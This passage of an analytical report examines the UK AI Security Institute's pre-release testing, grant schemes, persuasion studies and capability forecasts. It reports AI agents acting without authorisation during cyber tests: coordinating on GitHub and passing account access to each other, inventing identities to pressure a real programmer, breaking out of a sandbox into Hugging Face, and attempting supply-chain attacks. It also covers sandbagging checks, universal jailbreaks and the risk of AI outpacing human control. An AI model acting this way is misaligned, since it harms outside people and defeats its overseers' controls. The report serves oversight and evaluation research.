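The figures imply that Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (author's arithmetic). These are weak estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because the numbers are small and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same task, along with instructions for using its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so one agent's misconduct may have made misconduct in later runs more likely.

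AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October, with help from the NCSC, it had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could then resume most of its testing. It also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported. It planned an independent review with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

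AISI also decided to run future evaluations without internet access, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic. A real attacker can look up a newly discovered flaw or download a tool, while a model in a sealed network has only what the testers provide. Scores from these tests may therefore understate what a model could do. This loss of realism is acceptable for a public body, provided it reports the restriction with the result.

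### Accidents at other testers

AISI's incident was one of several in 2026. The table draws on accounts by Anthropic and AISI, and on eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

| Tests | How the models got online | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of several companies' models | AISI deliberately allowed internet access | Agents targeted real people and a software project |
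| Tests of Claude built by an outside partner of Anthropic | The set-up mistakenly left a connection open | Four incidents involving real systems |
| Test of a Meta model by the security company Irregular | The set-up mistakenly left a connection open | The model exploited a flaw in an outside service |
| OpenAI's test of its own models | The models exploited an unknown flaw in the test system | The models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |

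These accidents had different causes and need different remedies. Checking the configuration before each run might have prevented the accidents at the companies' outside testers, but it would not have helped AISI, which had opened the connection on purpose. At OpenAI, the barrier itself failed. The company now says that developers should not rely on sandboxes alone. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and tests the training system by having its strongest models try to break out of it.

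The models also had different information about whether their actions were real. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation with no internet access, so it had some reason to think that the systems it attacked were not real. This weakens those incidents as evidence of bad intent, but it did not reduce the risk to the systems' owners. AISI's agents had no such reason, although AISI said in August that it could not be certain when they understood that they were acting in the real world.

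The companies' response resembled AISI's. Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic had suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models for "several weeks" and resumed them after adding safeguards. Anthropic also scanned past transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found no other cases as serious as the four it already knew about. Using Claude to look for Claude's misconduct is an obvious weakness, though no team of people could read so many transcripts. During the suspension, outside testers could not check Anthropic's unreleased models for hacking risks, so an accident in one test can also limit the evidence collected later.

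### AISI's October guidance

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, argued that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, and that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. A test shortly before release comes too late for such risks. If a model can break into another company's systems during training or testing, it is dangerous weeks or months before launch.

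AISI's priority was to work with companies and CAISSI to establish technical practices and controls for the development period. The results could later inform formal technical standards. AISI said it was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

Four days later, CAISSI and two other American agencies published practices that are more specific about tests. The agencies recommend that operators list the few network addresses an agent may reach, block the rest, and discard each machine after one use. They also recommend planting "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not, according to The Vanguard USA. These measures address much of what went wrong in July. A strict list of addresses would have kept AISI's agents away from most of the internet, and blocking GitHub would have stopped them from passing accounts to one another there.

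Neither document solves the problem of measurement. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the international network of institutes had just completed its first guide to best practice when it met in Seoul in July, but that members were still raising open questions about how to evaluate agents.

### Reading a passed, failed or missing test

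A model passes a safety test if the testers do not find the danger they were looking for. The result covers the version they tested, with the tools, budget and time they had. A pass is also weak evidence about rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each run, it behaves well throughout n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that misbehaves in about 3% of runs therefore still has a 5% chance of a perfect record over 100 runs. Testers would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000 runs (author's arithmetic). A popular model could reach that number very quickly in ordinary use.

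A failed safety test is stronger evidence than a passed one. Once testers have ruled out cheating and faults in the set-up, a failure shows that the danger exists under the test's conditions. It does not show how often the public will encounter that danger, and this limit applies to the supply-chain attacks that GPT-6 Astra attempted in AISI's simulations. After such a failure, it is sensible to ask which of the test's conditions could also occur in practice.

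The lack of a test is not evidence that a model is safe or dangerous. AISI may not have had access to the model, as with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. In its first year, the institute also chose to concentrate on systems likely to match or surpass the best available, so it may have passed over a weaker model without suspecting or ruling out any particular danger. AISI does not publish detailed results for every system, so a model with no published report may still have been tested.

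## What research do institutes, companies and universities do together beyond testing?

Besides testing individual models before deployment, the institutes work with companies and universities on questions that apply to many models, such as how to keep future systems under control or how easily a chatbot can change people's opinions. AISI does this through agreements with individual companies, grants, and joint studies with academics. In the United States, NIST convened a large consortium.

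### Google DeepMind's research memorandum

AISI and Google DeepMind announced a research memorandum on 11 December 2025, when AISI had been testing the company's models for two years. Writing for the company, Isaac and Larter (2025) described three research topics in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*. One is how to monitor a model's chain of thought, which can mislead testers. AISI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already worked together on this topic.

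Another topic is "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows its instructions but harms the user's wellbeing. A chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking all night might be an example. The researchers also plan to simulate tasks from real jobs, have experts check and score them, and use the results to help predict how AI will affect employment. AISI's own announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, lists only chains of thought and the economy as initial areas, so the work on wellbeing may come later.

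Isaac and Larter promised shared access to the company's own models, data and ideas. Both sides also expect to publish together, but neither said how many papers or when.

On the same day, the UK government announced a wider agreement with Google DeepMind. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) gives AISI "priority technical access" to frontier models, and the two sides exchange information on matters such as signs that AI progress is speeding up. The agreement lasts 36 months, is not legally binding and commits neither side to spend money.

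The wider agreement also has a commercial side. Google DeepMind will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer and try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. Under a separate clause, taking part will neither help nor harm Google when it competes for government contracts. This is useful because a government that wants early access to a company's models might otherwise hesitate to turn down its products. DSIT signed the agreement and ceased to exist seven months later. The Cabinet Office presumably inherited the agreement, but either side could let it lapse.

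### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 to fund outside research on alignment and control. It began with over £15 million from public bodies in Britain and Canada, philanthropic funders, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government and others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts OpenAI's share at £5.6 million, about a fifth.

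The Alignment Project's first £15 million (about $20 million) is a lot of money for a small field, although researchers will spend it over more than one year. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder and Transformer's own main funder, had put about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

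AISI's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Applicants first sent a short proposal, which AISI researchers acting as "research sponsors" reviewed. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to be of practical use, and whether the team can deliver it. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals, and the sponsors spent several weeks helping those applicants improve their plans and budgets. The sponsors had no say in the final assessment, so that they could not favour proposals they had helped to write. Expert reviewers and a board chose 60 projects.

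About seven in eight applicants failed at the first stage, but well over half of those shortlisted received grants. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million.

Some projects are close to engineering. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing "Scientist AI", a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in ordinary language. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. Others are theoretical. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the study of rules and incentives to AI, asking, for example, what a system should remember and deliberately forget.

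Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board. A separate selection board makes the funding decisions, and AISI's rules require assessors to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, so his role doesn't mean that LawZero received special treatment. Because alignment is a small field, a fund advised by its best-known experts will often receive applications from their organisations.

It is too early to judge the research, because AISI recommended that projects last between six months and two years, and the longest will run into 2028. The scheme's future is also uncertain. In *Our priority research areas*, AISI expected to reopen applications in summer 2026. It later wrote on the main page of *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A single funding round gives young mathematicians and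 economists little reason to build a career in alignment.

### AISI's smaller grant schemes

AISI has run a separate programme on "systemic" safety, which concerns the effects of AI on the infrastructure and institutions that use it. It set this up with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder of British university research. *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) explains the rules. Hundreds of people applied. AISI funded work at the University of Leeds on how AI agents cooperate in telecommunications, and work at King's College London on the behaviour of groups of agents. Another project examined the privacy risks of models that can work out where someone took a photograph.

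A third scheme, the Challenge Fund, requires regular meetings with UK AISI and reports on progress towards financial and other targets. Alignment Project researchers also report on their progress, and AISI normally reimburses their spending monthly. Reimbursement protects taxpayers but may be difficult for a small charity without reserves.

A company may be ineligible for an Alignment Project grant if it has received more than £315,000 of public money under the relevant subsidy rules in the previous three years. These rules generally do not apply to universities and charities.

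### The American consortium

NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium aimed to get many organisations to agree on how to measure AI and to develop guidelines and standards based on evidence. NIST published its plan for the consortium on 2 November 2023, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the consortium's creation the following February. More than 200 organisations took part, including companies that make or use AI, universities and civil society groups.

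Companies had a commercial reason to join. In one of the member statements NIST published, the software company Adobe argued that AI tools must earn people's trust to be commercially viable. An agreed method of measuring safety could help a company earn that trust, and a company that had helped write the method would spend less on adopting it.

Outsiders cannot easily tell what the consortium added, because the members presumably contributed mostly to guidance that NIST then published under its own name. The consortium's size probably limited its work. Two hundred organisations can supply a wide range of experience, but a developer is unlikely to show an unreleased model or the design of its filters to a group that includes its competitors.

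In May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium, dropping "Safety" as it had from the institute's name a year earlier. The American National Standards Institute reported in *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) that the group would now focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting American AI technology. One of the consortium's six task groups is working on a "zero draft" about testing, an early text that a formal standards body can develop further.

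NIST invited new members and planned to continue part of the earlier work. Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST warned that they might have to sign amendments to their agreements. The new aims make it more likely that the consortium will choose topics because they are useful to buyers and exporters, and leave rare but severe dangers to NIST's own testing centre. The aims are not necessarily bad for safety, though, since a company that wants to sell AI to hospitals also needs reliable measurements.

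### Shared software and methods

AISI's free software lets outsiders use its methods without a grant or an agreement. On 18 June 2026 AISI released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the methods it developed while testing frontier models. The playbook complements Inspect, AISI's framework for running tests. AISI also published parts of the other software behind its evaluations. The same month it released RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when users ask, in five languages and in text and speech.

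The users of such tools are hard to count because anyone can download them without telling AISI. University groups and new institutes probably gain the most, since they would otherwise have to write similar software before running their first large test, while big developers already have their own. The Playbook can't supply what outsiders find hardest to get, such as a model without safeguards or the money for a very long run.

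### What makes a chatbot persuasive

AISI's experiments on persuasion are a good example of a public body working with academics. Researchers from AISI, Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT worked together on *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). AISI later announced the study's publication in *Science*. Some of the researchers, including AISI's research director, Chris Summerfield, work for both AISI and Oxford.

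Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in three online experiments, which covered 707 political issues and 19 language models. Participants in the treatment group rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, had a conversation of two to ten exchanges with a model that was meant to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final rating between this group and a control group that had no such conversation.

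They wanted to know what makes a model more persuasive. Giving the models personal information to tailor their arguments to each person added only about 0.4 percentage points, though many people fear that AI will sway voters this way. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Differences in the later stages of training could matter more, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that are thought to be equally large differed by 3.5 points.

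The instructions given to the models also affected how persuasive they were. Opinions moved by 8.3 points on average when the researchers simply told models to be as persuasive as they could, and by 10.6 points when they told them to concentrate on facts and evidence. Storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values worked less well.

The researchers also trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. This method raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest commercial models would therefore not be enough to prevent AI persuasion, because someone with modest resources could adapt a small model.

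Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. The researchers used a language model to check 466,769 factual claims and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims accurate overall, but for the newer GPT-4o the share was 62% when the instructions emphasised facts and 78% under other instructions. Lying did not seem to explain the persuasion, because a model that the researchers told to invent information made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

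### AI against skilled human persuaders

A model that moves opinions by 10 points might still be less persuasive than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, most of whom worked at Oxford, AISI or both, compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition. The researchers released the results in June 2026 as a preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and later added follow-up results.

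| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

To help the debaters do well, the researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. The coaching improved their results by only 1 point, which could have been chance.

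The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's lead may therefore be smaller in spoken conversation, where it can't deliver 300 words at once.

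Participants were bad at noticing false information. Inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones, and the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up. This puts more responsibility for accuracy on the people who build and deploy the models.

The last experiment tested behaviour instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

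Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about political issues, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from human persuaders, and they detected no remaining effect on donations after four and a half months.

The experiments are strong evidence that AI can beat skilled people in a short exchange of text messages between strangers, but much weaker evidence about elections. A lasting shift of 2 points could decide a close vote, but only if a campaign could reach enough people. Few voters may want to discuss policy with a chatbot for 14 minutes (the median in these experiments) without being paid.

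### Does company support steer the research?

Companies that support safety research could steer it towards questions that suit them. The rules of the Alignment Project, set out in its application guidance and in AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), give some grounds for concern. The right-hand column gives the author's interpretation of how a company might use each rule.

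| Rule | Possible use by a company |
|---|---|
| Each funder may score full applications by its own criteria | Support only the projects it likes |
| Limits on publication depend on the funder and the project | Ask researchers to delay or withhold results |
| Researchers own their results, but the project gets a free, permanent, worldwide licence that it can pass on | Use the results in its products, if the project passes the licence on |
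| For-profit applicants may receive investment in exchange for shares | Gain influence over a safety start-up, if it is the investor |

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI states that its money did not influence the selection and only allowed the fund to support more projects that had already passed review. The dates fit this account, because full proposals were due by October 2025 and OpenAI joined the following February. Anthropic and AWS had been funders from the start, so the dates do not show whether they influenced the selection. But AISI's staff reviewed the short proposals, and most applicants failed at that stage, so AISI probably had more influence on the choice of projects than any company. Ministers, not companies, also made the largest known cut to AISI's own agenda when they dropped bias as a topic in 2025.

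People usually defend company involvement by saying that the research could not happen without the companies' models and computing power. OpenAI makes part of this argument when it says that leading developers are in a unique position to do work that needs both. But it also says that they have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful research, and it meant its grant to support such work. For example, Bergemann and Morris study incentives, which presumably doesn't require an unreleased model.

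OpenAI's £5.6 million helped the fund but was not essential. If the fund divided its £27 million equally, each of the 60 projects would receive £450,000, and OpenAI's share would pay for about 12 of them (author's arithmetic). The other 48 could have gone ahead without it. The British government could also have provided OpenAI's share itself, since it is less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget.

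The persuasion experiments depended on company models, but the researchers used the closed models largely as supplied and trained their prediction model through a service that OpenAI sells. They still published results that OpenAI would be unlikely to advertise. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its claims were accurate about 13 percentage points less often.

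The defence is much stronger for research on chains of thought, because developers often hide the full text from their customers. A government cannot replace access to this text with a larger grant, and Google DeepMind could withdraw that access without breaking a contract. The companies' influence over joint research therefore comes more from what they let scientists see than from what they pay. AISI can do little about this by changing its grant rules, but it could address the publication problem by guaranteeing researchers the right to publish whatever they find, except details that would help an attacker.

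## Does this work make AI development more predictable?

Repeated testing has made the direction of AI progress easier to predict than its timing. AISI's results suggested that models would keep getting better at hacking, and they did, but faster than its trends implied. Much weaker evidence supports forecasts of how models will behave or how much harm they will do.

### How repeated tests become a forecast

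A single evaluation describes only one model, so to make a forecast, testers give successive models the same tasks, plot the results against the models' release dates, fit a line and extend it. A percentage score stops at 100, so they need a measure that can keep growing, such as METR's time horizon. For each model, METR estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled human needs to complete it, before the model's success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%.

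If the horizon always takes the same time to double, it follows the formula

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/T)

where h0 is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then and T is the doubling time. In logarithms to base 2 this becomes a straight line, log₂ h(t) = log₂ h0 + t/T, so testers can work out T from the line's slope. Suppose the best model can do 10-minute tasks now and the best model a year later can do 40-minute tasks. The horizon has doubled twice in 12 months, so T is six months, and the forecast for the following year is 160 minutes.

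That forecast assumes that whatever drove progress so far will continue at the same rate. The formula does not include chips, training methods or investment, so it cannot be used to predict when one of them is about to run short or speed up.

### AISI's cyber forecasts

AISI applies this method to its narrow cyber tasks. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks, asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take, and then fitted an exponential curve to the best models of each period. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the model could use 2.5 million tokens per task.

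In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when "reasoning" models that work through problems step by step appeared. Over two years, a 16-minute horizon would grow 8-fold on the first estimate, to about two hours, and about 34-fold on the second, to about nine hours.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a similar estimate by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, which used METR's method and ten professional security experts. The author calculated the growth figures in the table.

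| Estimate | Kind of task | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Cyber | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 19 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times |
| AISI's reading of METR's data, since late 2024 | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 53 times |

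Estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on the period they cover. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months counting from 2019 and 5.7 months counting from 2024. AISI's two estimates also cover different periods, so the change from 8 months to 4.7 probably reflects the later starting point as well as better models. Using a longer period gives forecasters more data but includes years when progress may have had other causes.

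AISI checked whether any single model was responsible for the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Even that narrow range implies growth of anywhere from 28 to 58 times over two years. The check also misses some of the uncertainty, because the November estimate of the doubling time is well outside the range.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. At 4.7 months per doubling, the time horizon takes almost two years to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. Mythos Preview was released just over six months after Sonnet 4.5, and it succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six tasks of eight hours or more. This comparison exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking at the time. AISI could not tell whether the two new models were an isolated break from the trend or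 the start of a faster one.

AISI could not say exactly how far the models had exceeded the trend, because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. Without its cap on tokens, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon at all. The published trend therefore describes models working under a limit that a well-funded attacker would ignore.

AISI meant Zero Energy to be a harder test. Constantin reported that after the two Astra models solved it, de Zoete wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." According to Engadget, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The forecast failed, although the mistake in the network's configuration had given the models an easier start than AISI intended, and nobody knows how long the range would have lasted without that mistake. Unlike the doubling times, this forecast must have rested largely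 on the staff's judgement, because AISI had too few ranges to fit a trend to them.

Progress can also be uneven within a single field. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate hacking skills. Average success rose from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evading detection. A combined score would hide this difference, which matters because an attacker needs to evade detection when targeting a company with a good security team. Irregular also found that Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This does not contradict AISI's result, because the two organisations used different targets, but it means that the term "hardened" is too vague to base a forecast on.

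### What the two trend reports measure

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests on much more than hacking. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that take a person an hour, but by mid-2025 they did so more than 40% of the time. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions, and the best models scored about 60% higher. On simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The models struggled with the later steps, such as keeping access to the computers they had copied themselves onto.

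AISI states that the report "should not be read as a forecast". AISI usually ran each task ten times per model and gave a standard error, which is the spread of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks (s/√n). If the spread is 0.4, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for a set of 70 tasks and about 16 for a set of six (author's arithmetic), which is why estimates for the longest tasks are so rough. The standard error covers only the choice of tasks, not the larger doubt about whether success on them carries over to real attacks or laboratories. AISI discusses that doubt in words.

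Two of the report's technical notes suggest that it understated progress. AISI sometimes tested later, improved versions of older models but plotted the results at the original release date, which makes the early models look better and the trend flatter. It also often lacked the access or time to elicit a model's best performance.

The eight-month doubling time had a similar qualification. Beside the chart, AISI described it as an upper bound, meaning that the true doubling time was probably shorter and progress faster. The report's summary omitted this and said that the length of cyber tasks was doubling "roughly every eight months", and the press repeated that version. A reader who planned around that figure would have been relying on the slow end of AISI's estimate.

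The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well people can manage them. It includes no new tests. Bengio and his co-authors considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at its current rate or, if AI systems began to speed up AI research, accelerate sharply. They also warned that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. The range of forecasts fairly reflects disagreement among experts, but it is too wide to be much help to an official who has to decide when to act.

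### How much warning defenders get

People who protect computer networks can make more immediate use of the forecast that open-weight models will eventually gain the hacking abilities of closed ones, but without the developer's controls. They can use the delay before that happens to prepare.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains the institute's latest estimate of the gap, 4 to 7 months. For each new open model, the testers looked for the earlier closed model that performed about as well. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on narrow tasks, a gap of four months. On AISI's cyber ranges it matched only Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of almost seven months. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

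If the delay stays the same, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November 2026, between mid-March and mid-June 2027 (author's arithmetic). Such dates are uncertain because AISI's results did not show whether open models could repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. The delay could lengthen if that jump depended on something open-model developers lack, such as computing power, or shorten if they find a way to copy it cheaply.

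A few months is enough time to install updates, close unnecessary connections and use a closed model to look for weaknesses before attackers can, but not to replace a hospital's old computer systems. AISI has also found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested, so a skilled attacker may be able to misuse a closed model as soon as it comes out.

When open models catch up, they may also be cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was considerably weaker on the ranges, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the cost of one run with Opus.

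### The letter to the prime minister

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave the institute's broadest warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November. The letter was mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. Companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models, and the directors believed that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

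The letter's main conclusion was that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially serious harm. The directors wrote that they believed this but remained "highly uncertain". They were more definite that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is no reliable evidence these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German news summary from HeadTopics, adds that, according to the letter, no known method can fully ensure that models always act as their developers intend.

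ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* connected the prime minister's warning with AISI's doubling times for cyber tasks. The doubling times are relevant because hacking and AI research both involve long stretches of unsupervised programming. But AI research also requires deciding which questions are worth asking, which AISI's cyber tasks don't measure. The claim about self-improvement therefore depends more on what AISI knows about how companies work, some of which outsiders cannot check.

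The directors were right to state their uncertainty, and a warning can be worth giving even if the people giving it think it may well be wrong. But the published extracts contain no date or probability, so nobody can later judge how good the forecast was. The Zero Energy prediction was more useful because it could be checked, and it turned out to be wrong. AISI could publish forecasts before each major test, such as the probability that any model will solve a new range within a year. After a few years, ministers would know how far to trust the institute's judgement when it has no trend to rely on.

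### Capability, behaviour and harm

Forecasts about AI concern at least three things: what models will be able to do, what they will do, and what damage will follow. The evidence is strongest for forecasts of capability. AISI, METR and Lyptus used different tasks and experts, and all found that the length of tasks models can complete, known as their time horizon, has recently doubled about every four to six months. But they share a method, so a flaw in the idea of a time horizon would affect all three results. AISI also notes that models fail at some tasks people do quickly and succeed at others people find hard.

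Behaviour has been much harder to predict. For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests and found no model that reasoned about deliberately underperforming, or "sandbagging". The report concluded that there was no evidence yet of models sandbagging or copying themselves spontaneously. This fairly described the models of 2025, but AISI had been looking for particular kinds of misbehaviour. The report did not anticipate a different kind that appeared seven months later, when agents in AISI's own tests invented false identities to pressure a volunteer programmer.

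Even a measured trend in behaviour would be difficult to extend, because future behaviour depends largely on developers' decisions. In AISI's simulations, the rate of unauthorised supply-chain attacks rose steeply from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra. But adding one sentence to the instructions removed most of the misbehaviour in the worst scenarios, and a developer could change the rate again with the next round of training.

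AISI found almost no relationship between models' general ability and how well their safeguards withstood attacks (R² = 0.097, meaning that ability accounted for about 10% of the variation). The effort a company had put into its defences seemed to matter far more. Forecasting how strong safeguards will be therefore requires forecasting how much companies will invest in them, and a rush to release a model could undo years of improvement.

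Harm is the hardest to predict because it also depends on attackers, victims and defenders. AISI's work on politics is an example of harm not rising with capability. Models became more persuasive, yet AISI found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained accurate beliefs and lost false ones to almost the same extent as people who used an internet search. AISI acknowledges that other studies have found otherwise, but its result at least shows that a more persuasive model does not automatically leave voters worse informed.

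For cyberattacks, the British government relies on expert judgement expressed in words. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile activity, which in British intelligence assessments normally means a probability of about 80 to 90%. It describes AI as "unlikely" to change what attackers fundamentally want. The head of the NCSC has also warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*.

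According to ITPro, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, which is some evidence of actual harm. The increase followed the jump in capability that AISI had measured in the spring, as one would expect if the tests were giving real warning. But victims may also have become better at recognising AI's involvement or more willing to report it, and one month of data is too little to establish a trend. Nobody has yet shown that a given increase in test scores leads to a given increase in attacks.

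### Do trends fail when governments need them most?

In *When AI starts writing itself*, Transformer set out the reasons to expect a break from past trends in AI progress. If AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, each generation could speed up the next. A study based on interviews with AI researchers estimated that progress could become 2 to 20 times faster. OpenAI warned in 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, that such a burst of progress "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

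If progress were twice as fast, the doubling time in AISI's February estimate would fall from 4.7 months to about 2.4, and the horizon would grow 34-fold in one year instead of two. If progress were 20 times as fast, the horizon would double every week, or about 21 times in the five months AISI needed to build Zero Energy. Chip shortages and slow experiments would presumably keep a pace like that from lasting. Even a doubling of speed would be difficult for AISI, which already struggles to build tests faster than models can solve them.

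A trend may also fail because testers can fit a line only to models they have tested, and in September 2026 AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1. If the best model in the world is missing, the institute's trend will lag behind actual progress, and companies may be most reluctant to share a model when it is unusually powerful.

The case for trends is that an imperfect trend line is better than none. AISI knew that Mythos Preview was unusual because it had three years of earlier results for comparison. The jump prompted international warnings to organisations to strengthen their defences, months before any open-weight model could do the same things. AISI's estimate also does not have to be exact to be useful, because a company that runs unprotected old computers should replace them whether the horizon grows 8 times or 34 times in two years.

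So far, the second case is stronger for decisions like that one, and the first is stronger for decisions that depend on a date. Governments cannot use trends to predict when a model will cross a particular danger threshold, and AISI does not claim that they can. The known errors have all underestimated the pace of progress. The doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7, the next models exceeded both trends, and Zero Energy lasted for no time at all. Planners would therefore be wise to treat the latest published trend as the slow scenario and prepare for faster progress.

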